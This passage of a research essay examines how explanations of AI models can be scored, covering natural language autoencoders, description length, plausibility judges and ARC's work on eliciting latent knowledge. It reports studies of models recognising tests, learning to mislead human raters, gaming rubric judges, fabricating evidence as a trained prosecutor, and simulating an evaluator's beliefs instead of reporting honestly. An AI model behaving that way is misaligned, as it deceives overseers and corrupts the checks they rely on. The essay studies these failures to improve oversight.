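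The researchers attribute this to the length limit, which was 150 tokens in these runs. A sentence that is the same in every explanation wastes space because it doesn't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. Praise for Carthage also wastes space. False claims that vary with the text can be useful to the reconstructor, and those stayed.

They offer two hypotheses for how the reconstructions could be good when nearly all the claims were implausible. One is that a few true details were enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the information in an activation may concern that word. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each description, which is about the last word, reached 0.67.

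The other hypothesis is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about recipes and another about court cases, the reconstructor can infer the subject from the kind of claim.

Both hypotheses may be right, and Dingeto found evidence for each in a different setting. The codes in the template stories are false claims that the reconstructor used. In the released Qwen autoencoder, most of the specific claims seemed to make no difference to the reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 of them, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes did noticeable harm. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be present. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstructions, so most of the score seems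 to come from the general subject.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and the August experiment used little data. Larger models may do better, since the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more accurate claims. But it explained only 0.61 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary Qwen autoencoder, so the autoencoder with the higher reconstruction score is not necessarily the more truthful one.

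*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Requiring the second model to predict from the explanation alone makes the explanation informative, but the reward does not depend on whether the explanation's claims are true.

### What the explanations get right

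Researchers have nevertheless used the explanations to find things they could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had concluded that the user really spoke Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

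The team also tested whether changing an explanation would change the target's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the target's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

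This shows that the reconstructor connects the words to directions in the activations that affect what the target writes. It is weaker evidence that the target had planned to write "rabbit", because adding a "mouse" direction might change the rhyme whatever the target had planned. The rhyme did not change when the team replaced the activation in Claude Opus 4.6 instead of adding to it. Earlier work with a different method had found this kind of planning in Claude Haiku 3.5.

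In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd answers much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not include the desired output, an odd number, so this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not reappear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

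Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were especially interested in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and it may not mention the test in its answer. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the explanation for any of them referred to a test.

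They made three comparisons:

- Among real coding sessions, they counted 4% as aware. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from those it has when a prompt states that it is being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate of awareness rose or fell as expected.
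- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The text itself changed in the first and third comparisons, so a verbaliser that roughly identified the text and associated exam questions with tests would give similar results. The second comparison is harder to explain this way, because the researchers changed the activations and left the prompt alone. Together, the results support using the explanations to compare sets of transcripts, but, as the team points out, they do not show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

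The explanations also helped with a harder task, auditing a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of the system that scored it. An AI auditor with an autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The auditor could question the model and test its own ideas, so it did not have to trust any single explanation.

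### Reading a calculation the model did not write down

Mathematics provides a stricter test, because the testers know both the correct answer and the answer the target gave. One evaluation used about 900 school competition problems collected by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The target had to answer without writing any steps, and the verbaliser described the target's activation from just before the answer. If the verbaliser could decode the target's computation, its explanation should have contained the answer and perhaps some of the working.

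On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma-3-27B gave 45 correct answers. The explanation mentioned Gemma's answer in 84% of these cases, but usually among other numbers. It made clear which number was the answer in 42%. Only 16% of the explanations resembled a chain of reasoning. When Gemma was wrong, the explanation mentioned its answer about half the time and never made clear which number it was.

One problem asks how many 24-cent cans of soup a dollar will buy. Gemma correctly answered 4. The explanation gave 4 as a likely answer, but it described dividing a dollar by 25 cents and mentioned candies and quarters. It conveyed the kind of problem and roughly the right numbers, but someone using it to check Gemma's working would have checked a different calculation.

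The testers then varied the price of the soup. In all three models they studied, the average activation across the variants was closer to each original activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was. The autoencoders were therefore too imprecise to reliably convey such a small change, even though the answer depended on it.

The verbaliser may have guessed some of the reasoning in its explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the problem and some sample explanations, wrote ten imitation explanations for each activation. A single imitation was usually worse than the real explanation, but the best of the ten allowed an equally good reconstruction of the activation. The reconstruction score was therefore not evidence that the verbaliser had read any reasoning from the activation, since guesses based on the problem could score as well. These target models may also have done little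 reasoning that an explanation could reveal.

Denamganaï tested a case in which the activation did contain the information. A model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A weighted sum of the activations could detect the hint's influence. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and models that read them recovered little of the information about its influence.

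Readers also had trouble with facts that were plainly in the conversation. Denamganaï gave them a true account of a conversation along with false versions that changed one or two claims, and scored how well they picked out the true one. A score of 0% means they did no better than with an explanation of something else, and 100% is perfect. A language model that read the explanation scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, but 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Readers of the Qwen explanations scored 58% to 74% when they only had to identify which conversation an explanation came from. Someone looking for signs of misbehaviour needs to distinguish a true account from a slightly altered one, because a false report of what a model did may differ from the truth in a single claim.

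More training on reconstruction does not necessarily help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations could reveal hidden knowledge, that a hint had misled the model, or that the model had silently made something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. They also found ways to reduce false claims, and the improved autoencoders, which can draw on several layers and positions at once, did better on these tests.

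## What does rewarding brevity add, and where does it fail?

The length limit on the autoencoders' explanations removed the praise of Carthage, which did not help the reconstruction, but left false claims that varied with the text. A brevity score has a similar effect. Every word lowers the reward by the same amount, so adding a word raises the total only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh that penalty. The penalty per word is the same whether the law is true or false, so a short false law can score higher than a longer true one.

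### The shortest total message

The brevity score is based on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the principle's main idea is that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates the link between patterns and short descriptions with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line program can print a sequence that repeats 0001 throughout, but the shortest program that prints a sequence of coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the sequence itself.

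In the simplest version of the principle, the best explanation z of the data D is the one that minimises

L(z) + L(D|z)

L(z) is the number of bits it takes to write down the explanation, and L(D|z) is the number it takes to write down the data for someone who already has the explanation. If the explanation assigns probability p to a reading, that reading takes log₂(1/p) bits, so L(D|z) is the prediction score in bits with the sign reversed.

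Suppose someone takes 100 readings of the probe's pull, evenly spaced between r = 1 and r = 2, and sends them to a colleague who already knows the distances. Each reading has two decimal places and 100 possible values, so sending it without an explanation takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. A colleague who has the true law can calculate the pull and needs only the random error, which takes about 2.05 bits per reading if its standard deviation is 0.01. Assume that each word or constant in a law takes 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

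| Explanation | L(z) | L(D\|z) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all 100 readings | 664 | 0 | 664 |
| The true law, in 20 words | 200 | 205 | 405 |
| The true law, plus an invisible body too far away to matter, in 35 words | 350 | 205 | 555 |

The list saves no bits, because it only moves the readings from the data into the explanation. A polynomial with 100 coefficients can also memorise all 100 readings by passing exactly through them, but at 10 bits each, the coefficients would take up 1,000 bits.

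The claim about the invisible body adds 150 bits and does not shorten the data. The words "and fades exponentially on a scale of ten units" add 90 bits, but without them the colleague would calculate the pull as 1/r² and need more than 3,000 extra bits to correct the errors.

Minimising description length can be enough to find a rule from very few examples. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applied this to puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has to apply it to a new case. The system used a network of 76,000 parameters with no earlier training. For each puzzle, it adjusted the network to shorten the puzzle's description, and it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. It produced answers without ever stating the rules in words.

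A brevity score also discourages true claims that do not affect the predictions. If the pull fades because space absorbs it, saying so adds 40 bits to the explanation without improving its predictions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between the "razor of silence", which means taking no position on causes that the evidence does not require, and the "razor of denial", which means concluding that such causes do not exist. The calculation in the table supports leaving out the invisible body, but it is not evidence that the body doesn't exist.

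### A shorter false law

The true law takes 200 bits in this wording: "The pull is one divided by the square of the distance and fades exponentially on a scale of ten units." The false law F = 0.908/r^2.14, which stays within 0.0035 of the true pull at these distances, takes 120 bits in 12 words and numbers: "The pull is 0.908 divided by the distance to the power 2.14." The readings take 206 bits with the false law, one more than with the true law. The total is 326 bits for the false law and 405 for the true law.

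More readings would eventually reverse the ranking, but the true law gains only about one bit per hundred readings in this range, so it would need about 7,600 to make up for its eight extra words.

The result also depends on vocabulary. A physicist could write the true law as "screened inverse-square pull, scale ten" and the false one as "inverse power pull, exponent 2.14, strength 0.908". The true law now takes five words and the false one seven, so the true law's total is shorter by 21 bits. Physicists have the word "screened" because they have met other forces that fade this way, so they can describe laws that resemble those they already know in fewer words.

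When explanations predict all the same observations, vocabulary alone can determine which one a reward for brevity favors. "Space absorbs it" takes three words and "its carriers decay on the way" takes six. If description length sets prior probability, each extra bit halves it, so the three extra words, at 10 bits each, make decay about a billion times less probable than absorption. A language with a single word for "carriers that decay on the way" would remove or reverse that advantage without any change in the world.

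### How much does the language matter?

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints them. This length depends on the programming language, but how much it can vary is limited by the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, the data's shortest programs differ in length by at most a constant c, which is the same for all data.

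The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program. The shortest A program is therefore longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument holds with A and B swapped.

If c is 10,000 bits and the shortest program is ten million bits long, changing the language changes the length by at most 0.1%. But the true law of the probe took 200 bits, and its false rival was 80 bits shorter. A constant of 10,000 bits is far larger than either figure, so the theorem allows either law to be shorter, depending on the language. Grünwald makes the same point about small samples, where the choice may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. Also, no program can find the shortest description of every dataset, so in practice people have to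 use more limited languages.

Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness with a refined version of the principle, which measures how many different patterns a family of formulas could fit. In one experiment, researchers generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's law, a psychological formula relating the strength of a stimulus to how strong it seems. Stevens's law, a rival with the same number of adjustable constants, fitted 67% of the samples better than the law that had produced them. Stevens's law is more flexible, so the refined version gives it a larger penalty.

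This makes the comparison independent of how anyone writes the formulas, at least for a limited number of well-behaved families. But an explanation in ordinary language also contains claims that are not part of a formula. The refined version would penalize the true law equally with or without the invisible body, because both explanations fit the same patterns.

A private vocabulary causes more trouble. Suppose the reader has trained with the explainer and learned that "mauve" stands for the true law of the probe. The explanation "mauve" takes 10 bits, which brings the total to 215. The code could also be a false sentence such as "The pull never changes", which takes 40 bits. Either code would score better than the readable true law, because the calculation leaves out the definition stored in the reader. The brevity score therefore rewards the two models for developing a code. The Alignment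 Research Center notes that defining arbitrary conventions of this kind takes little computation.

Scientists also invent terms, such as "screened", to save words, but a person can look up what "screened" means.

### Does simplicity point to the truth?

Occam's razor is the preference for simpler explanations, and people disagree about what it means and what justifies it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists six kinds of simplicity measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that the word "simplicity" is vague and that its relevance to decisions is unclear.

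Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, give an influential defence of simplicity as an aid to prediction, drawing on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A formula with more adjustable constants can follow the random errors in the data more closely, so its fit exaggerates how well it will predict new data. Under certain conditions, the exaggeration averages about 1.44 bits per constant. Subtracting this amount from the fit gives an estimate of how well each kind of formula will predict. The data can therefore help someone choose the form of a curve without assuming that nature is simple.

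Akaike's estimate concerns new data from the same source. It can help predict more readings between r = 1 and r = 2, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy at r = 10. It also treats the probe's two laws alike, because each has two adjustable constants: a strength and an exponent in the false law, and a strength and a fading scale in the true one. It therefore doesn't justify the 80-bit advantage that the false law got from its shorter wording.

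Statistical learning theory, a mathematical framework for machine learning, provides another defence. Someone who chooses from a small class of formulas is less likely to find one that fits by luck, so the chosen formula's fit is a better guide to how well it will predict. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) uses guarantees of this kind to justify preferring simplicity, without assuming that the true hypothesis is simple. But the preference for simplicity applies to classes of hypotheses, and the guarantees are relative to the chosen class. A sequel, Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (2026), extends the justification to methods that trade fit for simplicity, as the combined reward does. It also discusses whether the justification begs the question, given that it depends on the chosen class.

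Grünwald calls choosing simple models when data are scarce a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. It can work well even when every candidate is false. Suppose the data follow y = eˣ plus random error, for x between −1 and 1, and the only candidates are polynomials. As the data accumulate, the polynomial with the shortest total description gains terms and gets closer to eˣ in that range. But no polynomial equals eˣ, and each one fails far outside the range.

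Other defences of simplicity refer to truth more directly. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports Richard Swinburne's view that simplicity is evidence of truth, which he treats as a basic principle known without experience. Kevin Kelly argues that always choosing the simplest theory compatible with the evidence is an efficient way to reach the truth, and that this may be the only justification that isn't circular. Kelly's argument is about a search that continues as new evidence comes in, so it does not show that the simplest explanation of one fixed set of readings is true.

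### When the truth is too long to read

The probe's true law fits in one sentence. Other laws may have no short statement that people can understand, or finding one may take more resources than people have. In their report on the diamond vault, Christiano and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Both are counterexamples to proposed training methods, so they only need to be possible, not likely.

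In the first case, gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments, is more efficient than science. People learn by proposing hypotheses, doing experiments and considering arguments, and AI assistants could help them do this faster. But there is no guarantee that science and gradient descent find the same knowledge with the same effort. Training a future version of AlphaFold to predict how proteins fold might take much less compute than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

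Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. An explanation could therefore exist but take too much computation to find. In the vault example, the predictor might predict an attack on the camera that relies on an obscure fact about transistors, while the best explanation people can find within the computation limit omits that fact. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether people, with similar resources, could learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they know of no argument showing that they could.

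In the second counterexample, a search does find the best explanation. The method, imitative generalisation, looks for the change in people's picture of the world that lets them predict best. That change might remove their ideas of diamonds and robbers, or keep the words and change their meanings, instead of teaching them about transistors and leaving those ideas intact, as hoped. People could then use the new picture to predict the footage without being able to tell whether the diamond is still there.

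Even then, people might be able to work out how the new picture relates to familiar things. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own world. Discovering its rules from inside might take tens of thousands of years, but people who had the code might need only a few years to find where it represents everyday objects. The team was not satisfied, because nobody could describe how people would recognise the right correspondence.

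A complexity penalty can also favour a dishonest reporter. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the vault, while the direct translator only needs rules for finding each human concept in the predictor. If the predictor is small, those rules may be shorter than the model of human reasoning, and the penalty would then favour the direct translator. But if the predictor represents the room in terms of atoms or fields, a rule for counting the people in it may be very long. The human simulator does not grow with the predictor, so beyond some size it may be the simpler of the two.

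Compressing the predictor's information before the reporter sees it may not help either. In one family of proposals from the Alignment Research Center's contest, a second model makes the smallest summary from which the reporter can still answer a chosen set of questions. The compression is meant to discard the details needed to work out what a person would believe. But one very short summary records only what a person who saw the footage would believe about those questions. It omits everything in the predictor that means nothing to people, and it includes their mistakes. If the footage wrongly convinces people that the diamond is safe, the summary states that it is safe.

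Producing this summary might take too much computation, since the simplest method goes through every possible world. The Alignment Research Center expects the best practical compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate human beliefs in others.

### Counting surprise

Another approach is to score an explanation by how much it leaves to coincidence. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed the formula

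total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. The first counts the facts the explanation has to include that could easily have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts.

The example is a circuit with eight inputs, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, although it looks almost random.

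| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. The full pattern is that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE and the final OR is always TRUE.

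Minimum description length would give a different result for the same 256 outputs. "The output is always TRUE" describes them perfectly in five words, but it does not explain why this circuit behaves that way. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and scores explanations of why it behaves that way. It also allows a lookup table as the explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

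The approach still depends on the choice of language. Noticing the OR takes one bit only if we assume that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. A different assumption would change the number of bits.

So far, there are results only for tiny neural networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* reported a full explanation of a 10-parameter network that identifies the smaller of two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. The explanation had a total surprise of about 40 bits, 22 of which came from checking that two pairs of numbers in the network's calculation were almost equal. The Center considers a network fully understood when the explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into training the network, and here it plausibly did. Researchers also more or less understood a network with 32 parameters. They worked out what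 several parts of a 432-parameter network computed, but did not understand the whole network.

By then, the Alignment Research Center was already concentrating on a more practical goal it had adopted in 2025, which was to estimate a network's average behavior at least as accurately as random testing does with the same computation. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that an algorithm would read instead of a person. An explanation would be in a formal language, could be as large as the network, and might be just as hard for a person to understand.

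A very short description can also be of little use. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the whole network, but a reader would have to repeat the training before learning how AlphaZero chooses a move. The post suggests adding longer descriptions that take less time to run, but the Center does not yet fully understand how to describe a network's structure this way in any non-trivial case.

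## What does a plausibility score add, and where does it fail?

The false law F = 0.908/r^2.14 gets a better brevity score than the probe's true law because it takes eight fewer words. Someone who knows a little physics still has a reason to prefer the true law. Anything that spreads evenly outward in three dimensions thins out over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. This explains an exponent of 2, but an exponent of 2.14 would need a new explanation. Exponential fading is also familiar, since light fades that way in fog.

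The readings between r = 1 and r = 2 contain none of this knowledge and fit both laws about equally well. The judge adds it through the plausibility score. At 0.1 points per word, the false law's shorter wording is worth 0.8 points. If the judge thinks the false law is ten times less plausible than the true one, the false law loses log 10, or 2.3 points, and the true law scores 1.5 points higher. A judge can also reject implausible laws that fit the readings perfectly, such as one that matches the true law up to r = 2 and then makes the pull vanish.

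Developers can write down some background knowledge as fixed rules. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* notes that language models often propose equations that fit the data but violate basic physical principles. With physical constraints added, its method produced fewer physically impossible extremes and predicted a flow better. But a judge can also object to problems that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

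### Rewarding the explanation as well as the answer

There is some evidence that explanations improve when the reward depends on more than the answer. In *The Answer Lies Within*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to decide whether two sentences express the same relation. "Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki" and "Arcandor was known as Karstadt in 2000" look alike, but one is about a person and the other about a company, so the correct answer is no. Each model wrote an explanation before answering yes or no.

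One version of the training rewarded only the answer. It gave 3 points for a correct yes and 1 for a correct no, and subtracted the same amounts for a wrong yes or no. The other version added a bonus for the explanation whenever the answer was right. To calculate the bonus, the program counted how many phrases from a list appeared in the explanation and divided by the explanation's length. Each relation had its own list of about ten telling phrases, such as "enroll" and "attend" for the schools a person went to. Most of the phrases came from explanations the untrained model had written when it answered correctly.

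Annotators then rated 160 explanations from each stage of training. An explanation could earn one point for each of the two sentences it summarised correctly and concisely, and a third point for a reasonable account of whether the relations matched. Out of a possible 480 points, the explanations earned 302 before training, 325 after training on answers alone, and 405 after training with the bonus. The bonus also made the answers more accurate.

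But a high rating did not require a correct answer. In 40 of the explanations written after training with the bonus, the model had wrongly answered no, yet these explanations earned 101 of a possible 120 points. Points for the summaries make up at most 80 of these, so in at least 21 cases the annotators found the account of the relations reasonable even though it had led to the wrong answer.

The bonus also depended on an answer key, because the program used each sentence's correct relation to choose the list of phrases. When the true law is unknown, a judge's opinion has to replace that key.

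### Strange laws and familiar ones

If the pull actually followed F = 0.908/r^2.14, the same judge would still put the screened law 1.5 points ahead. A hundred readings in this range favour the true law by only about 0.7 points on average, so the explainer would need more than two hundred to overcome that lead. An explainer that repeated a familiar law from memory would score well with this judge.

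The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports that language models now rate the plausibility, novelty and impact of scientific hypotheses, which is cheaper than human review and captures more than simple text statistics do. Another survey, *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (2025), warns that models tend to propose conventional hypotheses rather than counterintuitive ones because they rely on established knowledge. That warning is about proposing hypotheses, but a judge that learned from the same texts may well have the same preference. The explainer would then seldom suggest a strange law, and the judge would give any such law a lower score.

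*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared model judges with human experts. The models came closest to the experts when estimating how likely a hypothesis was to be true. This is encouraging for a plausibility score, though experts can also be wrong about a strange law. Overall, the models agreed only weakly with the experts and often gave nearly identical, middling ratings. Such ratings are of little use in reinforcement learning, which depends on differences in score between sampled explanations. Comparing two hypotheses directly worked better, but the models' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

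Model judges also seem to favour text written by models. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they judged model-written research questions to be more novel than those in published papers, while experts in the field preferred the published ones. Novelty is not plausibility, but a similar bias in plausibility ratings would favour explanations written in the explainer's usual style.

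### What raters respond to

It is usually hard to tell whether highly rated explanations accompany correct judgments. Forecasting tournaments make this possible because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a tournament held from 2011 to 2015, in which people estimated the probability of world events and wrote explanations for their estimates. Other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of these explanations on a five-point scale, without seeing the probability estimates.

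GPT-4o scored the same rationales for sixty reasoning patterns, such as using statistics from past cases, oversimplifying, or expressing extreme confidence. The team combined these scores into one number, choosing the weights that best predicted accuracy in earlier seasons. Across 5,190 rationales, the combined score correlated with forecast accuracy at 0.23, and the human ratings at only 0.07. Both figures are low partly because luck affects how well any single forecast turns out.

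The raters preferred factual and concrete rationales, which tended to accompany better forecasts. But they gave far too much credit for length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which had almost no relation to accuracy. The raters also hardly penalised extreme confidence, the pattern most strongly associated with lower accuracy in the team's analysis.

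Human ratings did better in a second study, where raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the combined score's 0.16. When the team averaged over all of a forecaster's rationales, the combined score had the higher correlation, 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the ratings. So human ratings predict accuracy less consistently than the scored patterns do, though not always less well.

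Such a score would be hard to use in place of a judge of hidden laws. Karvetski and colleagues could set its weights because they knew how the events had turned out. The score also predicts whether the forecast is accurate, and a forecaster can be right for false reasons.

Model judges can also be misled by appearances. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a judge that compared different versions of research ideas. The judge treated citations of earlier work as evidence that an idea was not new. It gave more credit for novelty to versions that made bolder claims, which nobody had checked against the literature. Those versions were also longer, averaging 641 words against 504. A judge that reads only the finished text can't see whether anyone tested its claims. For example, the sentence "the pull fades exponentially" reads the same whether the explainer compared several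 laws or guessed.

### Training against a judge

A judge's biases do more damage in training than in a single rating, because training keeps looking for whatever raises the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the quality the developers want, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. Averaging several ratings of one explanation reduces ε but leaves B unchanged. If the judge likes long explanations, the longer ones in each group earn more, and training makes the explainer write at greater length even if r_true stays the same. Developers see only J, so they may take this for progress.

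*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in an early experiment with human judges. A model was trained to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, with a reward that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In one version, the approval rate rose by 6 percentage points after training, but hardly any more answers were correct. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

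Wen and colleagues also trained a model to write programs. People checking a program typically wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model wrote some programs that passed all the tests people thought of but failed on other inputs. The false law F = 0.908/r^2.14 has a similar flaw, since it closely matches the pull between r = 1 and r = 2 but fails farther out. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, but newer experiments have found similar problems.

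Many of these use a rubric, a list of criteria that a model judge checks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by stating a particular fact. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. The judge with the rubric preferred these answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%, and factual correctness fell. A rubric that gave the probe's explainer a point for naming the cause of the fading could similarly lead it to name several causes.

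Models have also fooled judges by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers, according to earlier work cited in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this kind of exploitation harder by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. A stronger judge scored the resulting answers up to 3% higher on one benchmark and 7% higher on another. But if the answers were explanations of hidden laws, even a stronger judge might not have the true laws to check them against.

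Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, based one model's reward almost entirely on another model's probability estimates. They used cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small model acted as prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model acted as juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

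One prosecutor, facing a juror that started at 0.1, raised the probability by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after it. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for. Honest methods such as logical argument also worked, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first.

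The prosecutor may not have been lying. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the fabricated claims were true, later training checkpoints accepted more of them than earlier ones did. An explainer trained this way might likewise come to confabulate while having no better explanation to withhold.

The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for bad methods. Teaching the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help on its own. The penalty works only because a checker can compare each claim with the list of evidence. A checker could likewise compare the explainer's statements about the readings with the readings themselves, but that would not show whether its explanation of the fading is true.

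Explanations can mislead a judge even when the model writing them has not been trained to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) varied only the explanation, keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. None of the judges in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reliably resisted persuasive wording when grading mathematics. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning makes even small models much more persuasive.

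### An explainer that copies the judge

An explainer can get the highest plausibility score just by predicting what the judge will believe. In the diamond vault example, the human simulator does this and earns the same reward as a truthful reporter wherever people judge correctly. The probe's explainer can do the same when it explains the fading. If the judge expects absorption, "space absorbs the pull" earns the higher plausibility score even if the carriers decay, and no reading can lower that explanation's prediction score.

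Friedl and colleagues made the argument precise with causal influence diagrams. In these graphs, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for a model's decisions and diamonds for its reward, and arrows run from causes to effects. In their weather example, arrows run from the sunshine to the measurements, from the measurements to the model's answer, and from both the measurements and the answer to the reward. No arrow runs from the sunshine, which nobody measures, to the reward.

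An evaluator can still guess whether the sun shone and reward the model accordingly. The model then earns

U = 1 if its answer is the value the evaluator considers most probable, and U = 0 otherwise.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable value by the model's own estimate. They call a model that always gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator". This term generalizes "human simulator", since the evaluator could also be a program.

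Their main results concern models that earn as much reward as possible however conditions change:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every such model is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training that has no preference among these models may still produce an evaluation simulator.

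Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect and gets every training example right. One model could learn to recognise correct code, and another could learn to predict the engineer's label. They would give the same answers until a program contained a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

If a judge mistakenly distrusts strange laws, the explainer can learn to avoid stating them. For example, it can learn from a few ratings that the judge always rejects exponents that are not whole numbers. The plausibility score alone would then reward the explainer for denying such an exponent, even when it had found one. The prediction score would discourage this only if the readings could distinguish the law it found from the law it stated.

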